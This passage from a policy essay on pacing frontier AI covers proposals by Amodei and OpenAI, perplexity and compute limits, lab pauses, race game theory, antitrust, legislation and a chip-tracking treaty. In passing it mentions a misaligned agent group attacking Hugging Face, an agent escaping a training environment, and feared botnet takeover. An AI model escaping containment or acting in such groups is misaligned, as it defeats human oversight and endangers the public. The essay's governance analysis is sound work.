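- **Fewer people need to cooperate.** The auditor can count how many people would have to agree before the ministry could cut off a town. If the number falls from 30 to 2, the ministry has lost a check even if it has done nothing wrong.
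- **Instructions change more often than the law does.** Some changes only repair faults. The ones to look for are those that alter who gets paid without parliament knowing.
- **Objections disappear while the work grows.** This may mean that the ministry behaves better, or that nobody is left to object.
- **Officials comply with rulings only one case at a time.** The department did this with Robodebt, and the tribunal's decisions contained the evidence.
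- **Courts rule after the action is over.** A rising share of cases that end because there is nothing left to decide suggests that judges are losing influence.
- **Overseers depend on the people they oversee.** Examples include an auditor who reads the logs with the ministry's own model, or a parliament that can't get the version the ministry uses.
- **A small group keeps a more capable system to itself.** The length of the gap matters, as does whether anyone outside the group can examine what it does with the system.
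- **AI systems make more of the large decisions.** Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make and how much they spend without supervision. They also suggest measuring how complex legislation has become, though lawyers managed to make it complex without AI.
- **Votes stop changing outcomes.** A committee can compare what the agents did before and after an election that changed the government's policy. If nothing changed, it should find out who decided that.

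## Limiting the pace of AI development when rivals may not slow down

Parliament can slow the ministry's agents because the ministry has to obey it, but no parliament has that power over every company and country building frontier AI. Each fears that rivals will gain whatever it gives up by slowing down. Pacing, or deliberately slower development, therefore has to work among competitors.

Companies have more reason to worry about this now that AI does part of their research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the speedup, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that continues, the leader may pull further ahead, as Davidson and colleagues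 expect.

### Calls to slow down, and the replies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society may need the option, while every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. One copy lists 1,171 names, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fist and Khan later put the number above 1,300 in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

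The signatories' personal comments differ a good deal, so a signature could mean support for designing a way to slow AI development or for slowing it soon. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a deadly race that companies must coordinate to slow, which goes well beyond asking for the option to slow down. Christian Ryan of Anthropic considers American support essential to the liberties of the free world.

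In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
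3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He attributes the change to faster progress since the summer, driven by AI's contribution to AI research, and to the attack on Hugging Face, which showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

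OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down, and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither endorsed the whole plan. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

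### What a limit could apply to

| What the limit covers | How to measure it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | Number of chips × their speed × time in use | Use better algorithms, or spend more computing when the model answers |
| Research done by AI | The date a new model starts work on its successors | Call the research safety work |
| Internal use | How many staff and agents use an unreleased model, and how much computing they use | Call ordinary use testing |
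| Release | The date outsiders get access | Give access to chosen partners |

A cap on computing goes out of date as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate given by the Centre for Future Generations, a company could do nine times as much under the same cap after two years.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the model itself. AI models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Log-perplexity is the average surprise of the model over a test text of N tokens:

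log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

A lower score means better prediction. If the logarithms are natural ones, GPT-4's score of about 0.91 means it typically gave the right token a probability of 40%. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at a score of about 0.76, which would be a probability of 47%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to commit to not going below a common limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

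The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and this is a serious gap. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI built them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A cap set just below GPT-4's score would not have limited that progress.

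Scores are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently and OpenAI uses its own private code for its test. A company near the limit would benefit from scoring badly, and doing that on purpose is easier than scoring well. Pachocki acknowledges several of these weaknesses and would combine perplexity with other measurements.

One way to limit AI-run research is to impose a waiting period. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

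These waits delay research by less than their length, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take just under 12 with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays research by about two days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If the new model would double their speed, the delays are 7 days and 45 days respectively. A waiting period therefore slows ordinary improvements very little and sudden leaps much more, which is useful if sudden leaps are the main worry.

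Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, so someone has to decide what counts. Much research, such as work on better methods for finding a model's mistakes, can make a model both safer and more capable.

A limit on release is the easiest kind of limit for outsiders to check, but it doesn't slow research. If a company keeps using a model it hasn't released, the public falls further behind the company, and that exclusive access could help a small group take power. A release limit therefore probably needs a limit on internal use as well.

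### The laboratories' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026.

| Company | Trigger | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Training its latest models for release by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | An agent escaped a closed training environment | Training and testing its most capable models | Until it was confident in added safeguards |
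| OpenAI, September | Its researchers' safety concerns | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It dropped the planned October release |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, November | A need to detect misuse better | General release of new frontier models | Until detection improves |

Each company decided for itself when to stop and kept control over when to resume. OpenAI claims that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Over the following months it announced still more powerful models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*. The pause may still have been real, but these announcements make its effect on the overall pace of development hard to see.

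Anthropic's delay seems to have produced some useful work. The company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the count doesn't measure their severity. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

At least one rival kept releasing models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

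Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it became a public company. One day's trading in a new share is weak evidence, but it counts against assuming that shareholders will always penalise caution.

### The race as a game

A simple game shows why voluntary pauses are fragile. Two companies, A and B, each choose to pace or race without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, with higher numbers better and A's payoff listed first in each cell.

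| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

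Now suppose the companies agree to pace, and any company caught racing loses 2. If an inspector catches cheating with probability p, a company that cheats while its rival paces can expect 4 − 2p, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Cheating is therefore the worse choice once p exceeds 50%.

To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to exceed 1/F, where F is the penalty as a multiple of the gain from cheating. A penalty of four times the gain works if cheating is detected more than a quarter of the time, while a penalty equal to the gain only makes cheating break even when detection is certain. A regulator that can't inspect well could therefore compensate with larger penalties, as long as people believe it would impose them.

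The same 50% threshold applies if the rival is racing, provided the inspector still punishes both. If the agreement collapses as soon as one company cheats, nobody is left to impose the penalty, and each company may race simply because it expects the other to.

Facing the same choice repeatedly can deter companies from cheating even without the penalty. Suppose they choose every few months, and each will race forever once the other has cheated. A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 now, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Pacing is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one half. This won't work if a company can win the race for good in one round, which some people expect once AI can do most AI research.

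### The danger that both companies share

The table leaves out the reason for pacing. Suppose each company that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and the disaster would cost each company 20. Each racer then adds an expected loss of 2 for both companies:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | −2, −2 |

Pacing is now the better choice whatever the other company does, even without a penalty. If each racer adds only 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.4 and racing is better again. Pacing becomes better once each racer adds more than 5 points.

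Much of the disagreement about pacing is therefore about how dangerous the models are. A company that thinks the risk is 10 points will want to slow down even if no one else does, while a rival that thinks it is 2 will see that slowdown as an opportunity. Showing both companies the same convincing evidence of danger might slow development as much as a fine would.

Even then, neither company counts the losses a disaster would impose on people who own no shares and had no part in the decision, so companies may race when the public would want them to stop. The public may also want them to go faster when the benefits go mostly to patients or customers.

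Real races also have more than two competitors, who start from different positions and can misjudge one another. If four companies limit their pace and a fifth doesn't, the four have to decide whether to keep doing so. Their decision may depend on whether the fifth is a week or a year behind them.

### Raising the chance of detection

Embedded evaluators could help most with detection. Amodei expects them to check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic already publishes long reports on its models, but Amodei admits that the company still chooses what to include and omit (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

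Evaluators don't have to notice a breach immediately. If they have a 30% chance of noticing it each month, they have a 51% chance of noticing it within two months. That is just enough to deter cheating in the simple game if a secret training run must last at least two months to be worthwhile.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR's estimate of how much faster the company was progressing came out the next month, giving outsiders information relevant to pacing. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators can't report secret projects they can't see. They also can't stop anything, unlike the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

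Inspectors can also check the use of computing power, since the chips and electricity for a large training run are hard to hide. They could compare chip sales with the chips they find, then read logs to see how the chips were used. Checking use is harder because the same chips can be used to train a model or to run one for customers. A company may also refuse to show logs that reveal its methods.

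### Promises that depend on what others do

A company can promise to pause if its model reaches a certain capability before adequate safeguards exist. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, says early promises of this kind are often vague and lack justification. He defends them as first versions that companies could try and then improve, since mature risk management might take decades. This is a reasonable way to learn, but it gives rivals little assurance because a company could also weaken its promise.

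In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes sense for a company that thinks it is playing the first version of the game, where a company that slows down alone gets 1. But if every frontier company adopted the same condition, and they really are only a few months apart, there might never be one with a large enough lead to be required to pause.

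Anthropic's November delay went further than that policy seems to require, but its rivals can't rely on conduct that it can change without their consent. A more useful promise would state what Anthropic will do as long as named rivals do the same, and how each company will check that the others are complying. That would be an agreement between competitors, which raises a legal problem.

### The antitrust problem

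American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of Amodei's plan that a promise to develop AI more slowly can look like an agreement to limit output. Courts treat a "naked" output restriction, one meant only to suppress competition, as illegal without examining its actual effects. If the restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts usually weigh its benefits against its harms under the more lenient "rule of reason".

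Good intentions may not protect an agreement to limit competition from antitrust law. A society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because antitrust law didn't allow the engineers to decide that competition itself was too dangerous.

The legal risk of an agreement therefore depends on what the companies promise. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow capabilities collectively with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it doesn't slow anyone. Companies already cooperate in this milder way. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks,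 which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

Existing antitrust exemptions help only in part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures the more lenient "rule of reason" test and, if they register, limits the damages they may owe. But the Act protects companies that do research together, so it is hard to apply to an agreement to do less research.

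The Defense Production Act of 1950 may come closer to letting AI companies coordinate a slowdown. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence in antitrust suits. Federal officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Whether a slowdown would count as preparation for national defence is untested.

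Congress could also pass a new exemption. It should cover only the limits, not prices, customers or wages. Outsiders should be able to read the agreement, and the exemption should expire unless Congress renews it. Alternatively, Congress could impose the limits by law, and then the companies wouldn't need to agree on them.

### Limits set by law

Amodei's outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and thresholds that companies may not pass without better safety and security. A qualified agency could extend the waiting period. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause.

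Such a law would change the incentives for American companies, because each would know that the others faced the same penalty. thezvi supports much of the outline but doubts that it would constrain companies much, since a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

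OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is less specific. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to loosen them only as safeguards improve. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the game, whether anyone complies depends on these details.

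The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, has a related weakness. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may improve detection while adding no penalty beyond embarrassment. By late November the companies were still discussing which standards to adopt, and Altman offered perplexity as a contribution to that work.

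### A treaty based on chips

National laws that slow AI development leave foreign rivals free to continue. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

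The coalition would enforce these limits by tracking AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so smaller clusters pose little danger individually. A hidden warehouse with 1,000 H100s could do it in about a month. Inspectors would therefore need a nearly complete record of where chips are, including those sold before the treaty.

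Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed threshold ineffective, so the draft also restricts research that could make dangerous AI easier to build. This is its most intrusive part. Inspectors can count chips, but they may need to interview scientists and protect whistleblowers to find forbidden research. The researchers also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

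The United States and China have so far discussed much less. In September they agreed to open a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, listed the subjects he expected it to cover: how to test models before release, keep human judgment in command, and alert each other to serious incidents. His remarks did not make clear whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

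Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but this is weak evidence for such an important commitment. The details of the incident channel had not been settled, and Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI in a speech in Shenzhen, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

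None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could still help with limiting the pace later, because governments that have exchanged accurate reports about accidents will have some experience of verifying each other's claims. The United States is also restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which may preserve an American lead and so make an American slowdown less risky. But the restrictions give China a reason to see limits on the pace of development as a plan to keep it behind.

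### The case against pacing

Slowing AI development may delay medical cures. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If he is right, people will die during any long delay from diseases that AI could have cured. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also think slowing down should not be taken lightly. They would begin with preparations that do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated.

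How much society would give up by slowing AI depends on what slows down. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models during a waiting period, and many don't yet make full use of them. *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI's economic effects to take decades because people adopt technology slowly. If so, a six-week delay to frontier models would postpone few benefits. But the essay also rejects the premise behind pacing, arguing that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. It recommends making society more resilient instead.

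Amodei rejects a full pause because foreign rivals may not stop, which is the objection to slowing down that he takes most seriously. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, and the country could make only a few more such delays before losing it. He would protect the lead with chip controls and better security against theft. thezvi replies that the American lead is larger than it looks, because catching up with a leader is easier than advancing the frontier. If Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

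A pause in training can also lead to a larger jump when it ends. If companies stopped training for a year but kept buying chips and improving algorithms at the rates given by the Centre for Future Generations, the first run afterwards could have 12 to 15 times the effective input of the last one before the pause. Without the pause, the companies might have reached the same level, but they would have built several models along the way and learned from each.

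During shorter delays, effective training input builds up much less, by only about a third after six weeks. After a longer pause, the agreement could limit how quickly companies scale up again. If they could at most double their effective training input every three months, they would need about 11 months to use a twelvefold increase, and evaluators could examine each step. This works only if companies keep to the agreement when they have the most to gain by leaving it.

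The last objection is that an agreement to pace would be a cartel. In the game, each company gets 3 when both pace, but the table doesn't show why. They may be avoiding a disaster, or they may be charging customers more for older models because no competitor is about to release a better one. An outsider would see the same agreement in either case.

Critics have made versions of this charge for some time. David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Anthropic's leaders sincere. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that large laboratories can afford the lawyers that complicated rules require and would end up writing the rules. He also asks who would control the officials in charge of AI.

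Even honest companies can write rules that suit them. A limit that applies only at the frontier may help smaller companies, which can keep improving while the leaders wait. But requiring every new developer to have a permanent team of evaluators and a 300-page risk report before it may train anything would help the leaders.

Capture is possible even when the limit is sensible. Five chief executives who agreed privately on how fast AI should advance would be making a decision that binds everyone, even if they chose the speed the public would have chosen. The companies can supply measurements and argue for a particular limit, but a legislature should set it, or name the body that does, after hearing from the companies' competitors and customers. The legislature should also be able to change the limit over the companies' objections, because otherwise the slowdown gives it more time to decide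 without increasing its authority.
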